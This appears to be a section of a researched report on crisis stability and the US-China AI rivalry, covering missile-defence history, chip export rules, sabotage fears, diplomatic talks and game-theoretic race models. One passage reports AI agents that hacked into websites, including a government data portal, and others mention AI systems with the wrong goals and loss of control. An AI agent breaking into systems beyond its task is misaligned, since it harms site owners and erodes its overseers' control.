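A missile defence is much more useful to a government that shoots first, so it can be threatening even though it cannot destroy a city. Suppose two rivals each have 1,000 warheads, and one also has 90 interceptors that each stop one warhead. If the side without interceptors fires all its warheads, 910 get through, so the defence is almost useless. If the side with interceptors attacks first and destroys 900 warheads on the ground, its rival can fire only 100 back, and just 10 get through.

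Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), explained how it can fail even when nobody wants a war. He imagined a homeowner who comes downstairs with a gun and finds an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he fears the other is about to, and each knows the other has the same fear. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

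The logic fits in one line. Count peace as a loss of 0, and call the loss from striking first F and the loss from being struck first S. If r is the probability that the rival is about to strike, waiting has an expected loss of r × S, so striking first looks better when:

r > F ÷ S

If a nuclear war would mean a loss of 90 for the side that starts it and 100 for the victim, a government should strike only if it is more than 90 percent sure that an attack is coming. If a shield reduces the attacker's loss to 30, the threshold falls to 30 percent. The other side can do the same calculation and may put its forces on alert. The government with the shield then sees the alert and raises its estimate of the probability of an attack. Each step is a reasonable precaution, but together they can raise both sides' estimates above their thresholds.

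The danger of an imminent attack can arise within minutes, unlike the shift in power that drives preventive war. VRYAN's designers nevertheless treated long-term decline as a sign that an attack might be coming.

### Limits that satellites could check

Soviet leaders did not accept this argument at first. In 1967 Premier Alexei Kosygin told President Lyndon Johnson that defensive weapons saved lives and that offensive ones were the problem. Five years later the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which barred each from building a defence of its whole territory. It allowed each country two defended areas with up to 100 interceptors in each, and they reduced this to one area in 1974.

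Each side could check most of this with satellites, and the treaty banned interference with them and deliberate concealment from them. It also limited large radars, which take years to build and are hard to hide. New early-warning radars had to be on the edge of the country and face outwards, because one deep inside could help guide interceptors. A photograph could therefore show whether a radar was legal, even if its owner lied about its purpose.

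In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space. The United States called it a violation of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and kept complaining until the Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. The treaty's limit had worked, though slowly, without anyone needing to threaten force.

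### Moscow's answer to the Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme to find a way to shield the United States from nuclear missiles, perhaps with weapons in space. Andropov replied in the newspaper Pravda that a layman might find the idea attractive, but that the United States was still building offensive missiles and seeking the ability to strike first. According to Miles, Warsaw Pact leaders feared that accurate new American missiles would destroy most Soviet weapons on the ground and that SDI would stop the rest. Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko later told his American counterpart that the threat was "clear almost to the point of being primitive".

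The Soviet Union responded to SDI with diplomacy and research. At the 1986 Reykjavik summit, Mikhail Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons if Reagan would confine SDI to the laboratory, and the talks collapsed when Reagan refused. Soviet scientists also worked on weapons of their own and on ways to defeat a shield, such as decoys and extra warheads. The physicist Andrei Sakharov argued publicly that such countermeasures would be much cheaper than the shield. In 1987 Gorbachev stopped making limits on SDI a condition for a treaty on medium-range missiles.

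SDI's slow progress made this patience easier. Reagan guessed that a shield might take twenty years or more, and the United States dropped the programme in 1993 without having built one. SDI therefore shows how Moscow reacted to the prospect of a disarming advantage, but not how it would have reacted to a working shield.

The programme also exposed a weakness in the treaty, whose drafters had mainly interceptor missiles and radars in mind. In 1985 Reagan's officials claimed that the treaty allowed tests of space weapons that used new technologies such as lasers, but many senators disagreed. The United States left the treaty in 2002 after giving six months' notice. Russia objected but did not use force, and later developed weapons that could get around American defences.

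| | Japan's naval ratio | VRYAN | ABM Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| How did the line arise? | Planners estimated what an attacking fleet would need | KGB specialists weighted thousands of pieces of data | The two rivals negotiated it |
| Did the rival know it? | Yes, and it had a similar estimate | Apparently not in 1983 | Yes, it had signed the treaty |
| Could the rival check it? | Mostly, by counting ships | No | Largely, by satellite |
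| What happened when a state crossed it? | Japan accepted less at first, then rearmed, and went to war when it expected its position to collapse | The score is not known to have fallen below 40 | Moscow dismantled an illegal radar, and Washington later left the treaty |

### From warships to software

Governments can count large data centres much as they once counted battleships and radars. The ABM Treaty's limits on radars suggest that an agreement on AI should also focus on whatever takes longest to build, which probably means chip factories and data centres. But governments cannot infer a data centre's purpose from its location, as they could to some extent from a radar's position and direction.

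The naval treaties show how states can get around a limit on equipment. When the Washington treaty restricted battleships, governments built cruisers, and a limit on training compute would give AI companies a similar reason to find better methods. Japan also cheated on quality. It declared the cruiser Mogami at 8,500 tons when the ship was far heavier, and later fitted it with bigger guns. After leaving the treaties, it hid the size of its battleship Yamato from the Americans. But Japan could not quickly double its number of battleships, and foreign observers could see that it had a large navy. A company can improve a model without outsiders noticing, so inspectors could count every chip correctly and still be wrong about who was ahead.

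Software is also easy to copy. A battleship took years to build, but a spy who stole a finished model could copy it in hours, so a state with 60 percent of its rival's AI capability might catch up in a day. It would still need chips to run the stolen model, and a leader with 16 times as much computing power could run many more copies. Chips are therefore a better basis for a ratio than models, though a ratio of chips would miss much of what matters.

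A single score for AI power would be as tempting to leaders as VRYAN was, and it could reach the danger point much faster. If the Soviet economy had grown at 2 percent a year and the American economy at 4, and VRYAN had measured nothing else, the score would have taken about six years to fall from 45 to 40. If the trailing country grew at 3 percent a year and the leading one at 30, the same fall would take six months, without either side doing anything hostile. If the trailing state kept its threshold secret, as the KGB did, the leader could push the score below it without knowing it existed.

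Crisis stability applies to sabotage as well as missiles. A secret route into a rival's computer network may stop working once someone uses or discovers it, so two states that fear sabotage may each have a reason to attack first. Backup copies stored elsewhere would reduce what the attacker gains and make waiting safer. Under MAIM, states would leave their AI projects open to sabotage, following the reasoning of the ABM Treaty, but a network's vulnerability is harder to verify than the absence of interceptors. A satellite can confirm that a field contains no missiles, but a state may have to break into its rival's network to check that the network is still vulnerable.

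## What governments have done about rivals' AI since 2022

Neither the United States nor China has publicly named a level of AI that it would use force to stop the other from reaching. Since 2022 they have restricted each other's supplies, accused each other of theft and begun talks. The limits in their trade rules are the most precise evidence of what worries them, but they enforce those limits by refusing licences or imposing fines.

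### What leaders have said

On 16 September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, announced a change in American policy on technology exports. The United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. Sullivan said it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in fields such as advanced chips. He did not say how large a lead would be enough. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that catching up would only bring further restrictions.

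Two years later, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. It wanted the Pentagon to give AI projects the highest priority for supplies. Congress has not created such a programme. In September 2026 President Trump declared that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026). Taken literally, this is the belief that Burdette and Demelash consider most dangerous, because it implies that the loser is left with nothing. But the slogan is a poor guide to what Trump would risk to stay ahead, because he was also letting Nvidia sell fairly powerful chips to China, and two weeks later he agreed to hold regular talks with Beijing about AI.

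Fear of AGI had influenced American policy before Trump returned to office. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes researchers and officials who believed that the first country to reach AGI might gain irreversible dominance, and who helped create the chip controls of October 2022. The article also shows that companies used the same fear to win defence contracts and resist regulation. In 2018, for example, Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. Officials' fear may have been sincere even though companies profited from it, but these commercial motives make American rhetoric a less reliable sign of how threatened the government felt.

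In 2017, China's government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. But in public, Chinese leaders complain more about being denied technology than about the size of the American lead. Premier Li Qiang warned in July 2025 that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. When the United States tightened its chip rules in November 2026, a Foreign Ministry spokesman called this "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*.

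This emphasis suits a country that is behind. Calling an American lead of a certain size intolerable would admit weakness and show Washington what China fears most. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du, in *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026), think that Beijing does worry about the gap and fears that slowing down would leave it further behind. Washington fears that slowing down would let China catch up.

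### The limits on chips

The Commerce Department's rules of 7 October 2022 applied Sullivan's policy by setting two numerical limits for chips, one on arithmetic speed and one on connections to other chips. A chip that exceeded both needed a licence for export to China. The department justified the rules by citing the Chinese military's use of advanced computing, including for weapons design.

Officials score a chip's arithmetic by multiplying its trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, can do 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992. The limit was 4,800, and the limit on connections was 600 gigabytes a second, exactly the A100's speed. The department had therefore set its limits around a chip that was already two years old. Nvidia's new H100 scores about 15,800, more than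 three times the arithmetic limit.

Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which could do as much arithmetic as the originals but had slower connections. They were legal because a chip needed a licence only if it exceeded the limits on both arithmetic and connection speed. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s and then built R1 from V3. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the limit on connection speed and added lower arithmetic limits for chips that pack a lot of computing into a small area. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which one of these lower limits began.

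| Date | American rule | Best Nvidia AI chip China could legally buy |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence needed above 4,800 if connections are also fast | H800, with about the same arithmetic score as the H100 |
| October 2023 | Licence needed above 4,800, or less for densely packed chips | H20, at 2,368 |
| April 2025 | Licence needed for the H20 too | Much weaker chips, unless Washington granted a licence |
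| Summer 2025 | Washington agrees to license the H20 | H20 |
| From December 2025 | Washington agrees to license the H200 | H200, at about 15,800 |

The limit of 4,800 stayed the same while American chips improved. Nvidia's B200, announced in 2024, scores about 36,000, or 7.5 times the limit. A fixed limit widens the American advantage every time Nvidia releases a better chip. A government seeking the largest possible lead would want that, but it would make little sense for one that only wanted to stay a year ahead.

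Trump's decision to license the H200 implied a different aim. The H200's score is three times the 2022 limit and less than half the B200's, so it leaves China roughly one generation behind, which is close to the policy Sullivan had abandoned. In November 2026 Trump said he wanted to sell China only "older chips". He said he would accept selling it none, but that China would then make its own. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that his cabinet was divided, with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in favour of sales and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent more hawkish.

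Bessent said that month that China had placed few orders for the better chip, the H200 (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). He attributed this to China's effort to build its own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind. If Chinese leaders believed that a short American lead could soon become permanent, they would have a strong reason to buy every H200 on offer. Their reluctance suggests that they worry more about depending on a supplier that Washington can cut off, and that they expect to have time to replace it. But smuggling and rented chips may also have reduced demand for legal purchases.

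### Closing the rental market

A Chinese company that cannot buy a chip may still be able to use it by renting time in a data centre abroad, for example in Malaysia. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, used to allow this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the bureau's earlier advice that a company renting out computing power was not exporting anything. In mid-November 2026 the bureau changed its position, explaining that foreign data centres must not become a way around the existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

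Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that will provide more than 12 million points of processing performance to a company based in China or another restricted country. The points are the arithmetic scores used in the chip limits, added together. TechCrunch calculated that 12 million points equal about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

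The 750 chips are very few by the standards of the leading laboratories. A 1-gigawatt data centre could hold roughly 700,000. If each of the 750 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, together they perform about 2.6 × 10^22 a day. A company could use them to repeat DeepSeek V3's training run in about four months, but would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations, the level at which American developers once had to report their models. Washington seems willing to let Chinese companies rent enough computing power for ordinary business or modest research, but not enough to train a frontier model.

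Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule counts linked data centres as one if they share work or resources, so a company cannot stay within the limit by splitting a single training run between them. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social networks use. It also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the American government sees a higher risk of diversion. American companies can avoid that requirement if they report on their chips.

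The rule can apply to chips that are already abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre may need authorisation if it later provides the restricted access, even if it bought its chips legally for another purpose. Enforcement will depend on whether data centres know who their customers really are. A Chinese company could presumably hide behind an intermediary, as smugglers already do with physical chips.

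The rule's timing owed at least as much to events in Washington as to any new measurement of the Chinese threat. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned days earlier after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although it falls under the Commerce Department. A week later Trump helped Huang return to his job. An analyst in Beijing would be wrong to read the rule as a considered judgement about how large the American lead should be.

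### China's minerals

China's strongest means of economic retaliation is its control of minerals. It produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, which manufacturers use in semiconductors and military radar. China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023. In December 2024, a day after the Biden administration extended its chip controls, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and some very hard materials used in cutting tools. It also banned exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to American military users.

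In October 2025 Beijing went further and extended its controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets. It said it would decide case by case whether to allow exports for making chips at 14 nanometres or smaller, or for AI with potential military uses. The United States had applied a similar limit to China in its 2022 rules, which used a threshold of 16 or 14 nanometres for the most advanced chip factories.

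These controls helped bring Washington to a truce. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of that month, China suspended its broader rare-earth controls and the mineral ban for a year but kept the ban on exports to American military users. Beijing had chosen measures it could reverse in return for concessions. Because China was also fighting over tariffs, its retaliation does not show where an American lead in AI would become intolerable.

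The rental rule tested the truce a year later. On 17 November 2026 China's Commerce Ministry said it would take countermeasures if Washington insisted "on going its own way", in the translation in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). This was stronger than its response to an earlier tightening that June, when a spokeswoman only urged the United States to stop, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026).

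The November statement had the basic form of a red line. It named an action that China would not accept and threatened countermeasures, but it did not say what they would be or when they would start. A week later, China extended its suspension of the mineral ban until 27 January 2027. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund pointed out in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that the extension only paused the measures and left the rest of China's export-control system in place.

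Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, offered a reason for the restraint in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. She said that bringing back the rare-earth controls would wreck the truce, and that Beijing should negotiate with the friendlier members of Trump's team. At the end of November, China did announce export controls on some robots, starting on 29 December. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), a German article for investors, cites a Reuters report that limits on some AI products would follow. It is unclear whether these measures were the threatened response or something Beijing had already planned.

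### Theft, copying and Kimi K3

A state that is behind can steal the leader's work, which narrows the gap without damaging anything. In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied documents about Google's AI hardware and software while working with Chinese technology firms. Prosecutors had to show that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit China's government, but not that the government had ordered it.

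China makes similar accusations. In December 2024 its national cybersecurity emergency centre said that American intelligence had hacked two Chinese technology organisations to steal commercial secrets, though it did not identify either as an AI laboratory. The two governments surely spy on each other's AI, and neither is likely to say how much it has learned.

Distillation has caused a more public quarrel. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The American government later accused half a dozen Chinese companies of distillation on an "industrial scale". China's government called the accusations unfounded. Distillation is a common technique, as The Straits Times notes, and the dispute is about doing it without permission. To settle the dispute, the two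 governments would have to agree on what counts as improper use and what evidence could prove it.

The dispute grew when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in 2026. The model came close to the best American systems, and a White House official accused the company of obtaining Nvidia chips illegally and using others remotely through Thailand. The Chinese government rejected the charge, and Moonshot did not respond. The official's evidence is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much of Kimi K3's strength came from banned chips, from copying and from good engineering.

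Burdette and Demelash expect the leading state to be more tempted to use force than the one behind it. After Kimi K3 gave a public sign that the American lead had narrowed, the United States responded with accusations, prosecutions for smuggling and, a few months later, the rule on rented chips. This is only a mild test of their argument, since the United States did not have AGI and was not about to lose a monopoly on it. The explanation American officials chose, that China had caught up by cheating, also made a mild response easier, because it implied that better enforcement could restore the lead. Enforcement would do much less if China had caught up through its own research, and Washington would then have to accept a smaller lead or consider something harsher.

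### Is anyone sabotaging AI projects?

No state is publicly known to have disabled a rival's AI project with a cyberattack. The closest thing to a public accusation involves DeepSeek, which limited new registrations in January 2025 because of what it called large-scale malicious attacks. A Chinese security company traced some of the traffic to internet addresses in the United States. Those addresses do not identify the attackers, because attackers often use other people's computers. Overloading a chatbot's website also would not stop its developers from training a better model.

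American agencies reported in 2023 and 2024 that a Chinese hacking group they call Volt Typhoon had broken into the networks of energy, water and transport companies, apparently to be ready to disrupt them in a crisis. China denied involvement. Hackers could use the same access to cut the power to a data centre, but the agencies linked the break-ins to a possible war over Taiwan, not to AI.

The lack of a public case is weak evidence that no sabotage has happened, because covert sabotage is meant to look like an accident, as Stuxnet did at first. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 percent chance that one side has sabotaged the other's AI work since 2022, and that such an operation would have had a 20 percent chance of becoming public. The lack of a public case should then lower the estimate only to about 26 percent. A missile strike on an American or Chinese data centre would almost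 certainly have become public, so the lack of reports practically rules one out.

### The strikes in the Gulf

Militaries have attacked data centres, but not because of a rival's lead in AI. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began their second campaign against Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Banks, payment companies and other businesses in the region lost services, and Amazon advised customers to move their work to data centres elsewhere.

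Iranian media said the attack in Bahrain was aimed at such centres' support for the enemy's military and intelligence work. Iran was already under heavy bombardment, it had no leading AI industry to protect, and Amazon's Gulf sites were not known to be training America's best models. The attacks were part of Iran's wider retaliation against the United States and the countries that hosted its forces. They are not evidence of how far ahead in AI a rival could get before Iran, or anyone else, would attack it.

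The Gulf strikes are more useful as evidence about means of attack. Drones costing a tiny fraction of the price of a data centre could put one out of action, and the damage quickly spread to civilian businesses. Customers with copies of their data in other countries could carry on, which supports the argument that a single strike would do little lasting harm to a dispersed AI project. The strikes are not evidence of how Washington would respond to a similar attack in peacetime, because it was already at war with the attacker.

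### A sudden gain in hacking

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own products. None of the partners it named at the launch was Chinese.

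For Beijing this was an unusually clear example of a sudden American advantage. The system had an obvious military use, an American company controlled who could have it, and Chinese experts could not test it. Any flaw that Microsoft repaired would also be fixed on computers in China, but the programme offered no such help to makers of purely Chinese software. China has since expressed concern that Mythos could be used as a weapon against its interests, according to The Straits Times. American officials were alarmed too. Bessent and the chairman of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, called in the heads of large banks to discuss the danger to the banks' systems.

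As far as is publicly known, China responded with criticism, talks and work on its own models. It did not publicly demand that Anthropic shut the model down, or threaten to act if the United States built a better one. This suggests that an American lead in finding software flaws, even a sudden one, is not enough by itself to make China use open force.

The American lead may have been tolerable because it looked temporary. By Barry's later measure, a leading Chinese model was only months behind on cyber tasks. In the threshold model, a shift that lasts half a year gives a worried state little reason to start a war, because most of the danger period has passed by the time the state can prepare an attack. Defenders can also repair the flaws found by the first AI model capable of these tasks. China would find it much harder to wait out an American ability to track every Chinese missile submarine.

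Washington makes the opposite argument about the same kind of capability. Bessent said in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models already being used for cyberattacks. Each side can therefore honestly describe its own hacking systems as protection and the other's as a threat.

When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and tighter limits on chips for China, Chinese authorities accused him of "fearmongering" and American laboratories of "malicious competition". Chinese officials had some reason to be suspicious, since his proposals would have slowed China's AI as well as America's. Trump also rejected Amodei's warning, calling the idea that AI threatened humanity's existence a hoax.

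In 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked how Beijing or Washington would convince the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack. If the agents had entered a Chinese power company's network, Beijing would have had to judge within hours whether the intrusion was an accident or the start of a war.

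### From Beijing to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi began a new round of talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026, and they agreed to work towards a relationship of "strategic stability". In nuclear strategy the phrase usually includes crisis stability, but Xi used it much more broadly. In Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026), he describes a relationship based on cooperation, with "moderate competition" and manageable differences.

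In September, during a round of economic negotiations, American and Chinese officials held what China's Commerce Ministry called their first dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then visited Washington, and the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue in November and create a communication channel for AI incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. They described the agreement similarly but used different names for its subject. The White House said the leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), while Chinese announcements kept using the older term.

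Bessent said on 10 November that the channel would let either side quickly warn the other about a serious incident, and that the dialogue would cover how to test advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He did not say what would count as an incident. A stolen model, an AI-assisted intrusion and a market crash could all qualify, as the investor Stephen Wu pointed out, and a different official would be the right one to answer the call in each case.

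Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department released the rule on rented chips. According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The two leaders also agreed to draw up a plan for the wider relationship. Trump told reporters the next day that they would create "joint guardrails", because superintelligence might be "too super". He gave no details, but this was a change from his earlier argument that regulation would help China to win.

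Bessent described a more specific understanding that neither country should launch a major military operation without a person involved in the decision. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this understanding does not appear in any written statement from the meeting. China's account mentions human control of AI but not military operations. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that Bessent's wording could let a commander approve a whole campaign once and leave AI to choose thousands of targets, or could require the commander to confirm every strike.

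The talks have mostly addressed the fear that somebody will lose control of AI, and much less the fear that one country will dominate the other. Both governments benefit from knowing when a strange intrusion was an accident, whoever is ahead. But nothing they announced in 2026 limits the lead either country may gain, and Bessent said the military understanding would not affect their competition for supremacy. The United States tightened its chip rules in the same week as the summit, so Chinese leaders could believe that Trump wanted to avoid an accidental war and still expect him to exploit a decisive advantage.

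Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, thinks that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve the talks. If he is right, a model like Kimi K3 that matched the best American systems could weaken Washington's interest in the talks just when both sides most needed them. Chan also considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

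### Reading restraint

China is not known to have used force over the present American lead in computing power or AI models. If China has a threshold for using force, and judges the lead much as outside analysts do, that threshold must be higher than the present lead, but it could be slightly higher or much higher.

Restraint can have several causes, as MIRI pointed out, and a sudden American breakthrough could remove some of them. Chinese leaders who had doubted AI's importance might change their minds, and those who had expected to catch up might lose hope, but fear of nuclear war would still hold them back.

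American restraint is no easier to interpret, partly because the government is divided. Lutnick and Bessent disagreed over how many chips China should have, and Trump sided with each of them at different times. If the government cannot agree on how large a lead it wants, it probably hasn't agreed on the smallest lead it could tolerate.

The next evidence will come from trade. Trump and Xi are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, and the suspension of China's broader rare-earth controls ends on 10 January 2027. Data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies have until about mid-February to obtain American licences. If Beijing gave up the trade truce to keep those rented chips, that would be the first clear sign that it valued access to computing power more than the truce. An extension of the truce would be harder to interpret, because China might have found other chips, won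 a quiet exemption or decided to wait.

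## Game models, exercises and surveys

Neither the United States nor China has had to decide what to do about a rival on the verge of AGI, so researchers have studied hypothetical versions of the decision. Some model it as a game with a few parameters. Others run officials through a simulated crisis or survey the public on whether it would support an attack.

### A game in which both sides sabotage

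Root models the race to AGI as a game between the United States and China. In the simplest version, each country chooses once whether to cooperate or sabotage. Their economies grow most if both cooperate, but each country does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated.

The payoffs below have this structure. They are invented for illustration, with the American payoff first in each pair.

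| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| United States cooperates | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| United States sabotages | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Beijing cooperates, Washington gets 5 from sabotage and 4 from cooperation. If Beijing sabotages, Washington gets 2 from sabotage and 1 from cooperation. Sabotage is better by 1 in both cases, and the same is true for Beijing, so both countries sabotage and get 2 each. Mutual sabotage is the game's only equilibrium, meaning that neither country can do better by changing its choice alone.

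Root then adds "wonder weapons", destabilising weapons that an AGI breakthrough might make possible. In this version, a country that sabotages a cooperative rival gets such a weapon first, which raises its payoff from 5 to 8 and lowers the rival's from 1 to −3. Sabotaging a cooperative rival now yields 4 more than cooperating with it, up from 1 more, and a country that trusts the wrong rival ends up far worse off than before.

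Root finds that repeating the game makes this race more unstable, although repetition often makes cooperation easier because a country that cheats now can expect punishment later. The illustrative numbers suggest why repetition might at least fail to help. Suppose each country promises to cooperate until the other sabotages it, and then to sabotage forever. In the first table, cheating gains 1 now and loses 2 in every later round, so the countries have reason to keep the promise if the next round counts for at least a third as much as this one. With wonder weapons, cheating gains 4, and the next round must count for at least two-thirds as much. But if there is an even chance that a breakthrough ends the game before the next round, that round can count for at most half as much, which is less than the two-thirds needed to deter cheating.

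A further version allows pre-emptive strikes, which add to the instability because a country that waits may lose its chance to act. Only Root's last extension creates conditions for cooperation. It adds risks that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse of AI, systems with the wrong goals, and the spread of dangerous AI to others. In the illustration, suppose that these risks cost each country 2 unless both cooperate:

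| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| United States cooperates | 4, 4 | −1, 3 |
| United States sabotages | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

The most important payoff, the reward for sabotaging a cooperative rival, has fallen from 5 to 3. That is below the 4 from cooperating, so neither country has a reason to break a cooperative arrangement. Any shared loss above 1 would have this effect, but if there were wonder weapons the loss would have to exceed 4. A country that expects sabotage still does better by sabotaging too, because it gets 0 instead of −1. Two countries that already distrust each other could therefore remain stuck in mutual sabotage.

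This solution assumes that sabotage does not reduce the shared danger, but supporters of MAIM believe that the threat of sabotage would reduce it by stopping reckless projects. If they are right, a greater fear of disaster could make sabotage more attractive.

### Racing or holding back

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose either to develop AI at a baseline pace or to accelerate by moving resources away from reducing risk. In the model, neither country can attack the other.

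The country that reaches AGI first receives A, and the other receives a smaller benefit, B, from using the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than a half. If either country accelerates, both also lose c, which represents dangers such as lost control, new weapons in the wrong hands or a great-power conflict. Accelerating is the best choice whatever the rival does if:

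(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Suppose A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 50 to 75 percent. Since first place is worth 8 more than second, the extra chance is worth 0.25 × 8 = 2. The table gives the payoffs for two shared losses, one below 2 and one above 2.

| Choices | Payoffs if c = 1 | Payoffs if c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 each | 6 each |
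| One accelerates | 7 for that country, 3 for the other | 5 for that country, 1 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 5 each | 3 each |

When c is 1, both countries accelerate and get 5 each, although they would each get 6 if both held back. When c is 3, holding back together is stable, because a country that accelerated alone would get 5 instead of 6. Accelerating together is also stable, because a country that held back alone would get 1 instead of 3.

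Each country's choice then depends on what it expects the other to do. With these numbers, it should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will also hold back is more than 2 ÷ c, which is 67 percent when c is 3. If c were 20, the chance would only have to be more than 10 percent. But however large c is, a country should not hold back if its rival is certain to accelerate, because Abraham and colleagues assume that one accelerating country creates as much danger as two, though they acknowledge that two could be more dangerous.

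They conclude that to cooperate, each country needs ways to check what the other is doing. Such checks would be harder than counting chips. Beijing, for example, could not tell from outside whether an American company had moved its best engineers from safety research to building the next model.

A second version spreads the race over many rounds and lets the countries earn money from ordinary AI until AGI arrives. Let p be the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, H what each country earns in that round if both hold back, and F what it earns by accelerating alone. If each country picks one pace and keeps to it, holding back together is stable when:

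((1 − p) ÷ p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < H − F

With c = 1, the part in square brackets is 2 − 1 = 1. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round, the left side is about 0.11, so careful development needs to earn only slightly more per round than hurried development. If the chance is 50 percent, it must earn more than 1 extra per round, and if the chance is 90 percent, more than 9 extra. Leaders who came to believe that AGI was close might therefore stop cooperating even if their views of its benefits and dangers had not changed.

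If its rival holds back, a country would probably not earn more by holding back than by accelerating, because a company that releases a better model sooner can take its competitors' customers. Mutual restraint is easier to sustain if each country threatens to accelerate permanently once the other does. With that threat in place, and if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, restraint requires only that both countries earn more when both hold back than when both accelerate.

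Abraham and colleagues treat the countries as identical and assume they agree about the risks and that AGI is certain to arrive. They note that the United States may care more about building the most advanced models, and China more about spreading AI through its economy. If so, China might mind being second less than the model implies.

### When stopping is in a country's interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of the choice between racing to superintelligence and pausing to argue that a moratorium can serve a state's own interests. The choice depends on how far one country is ahead, how much the winner gains over the loser, how uncertain the technology is, and how bad it would be to lose control of a superintelligent system.

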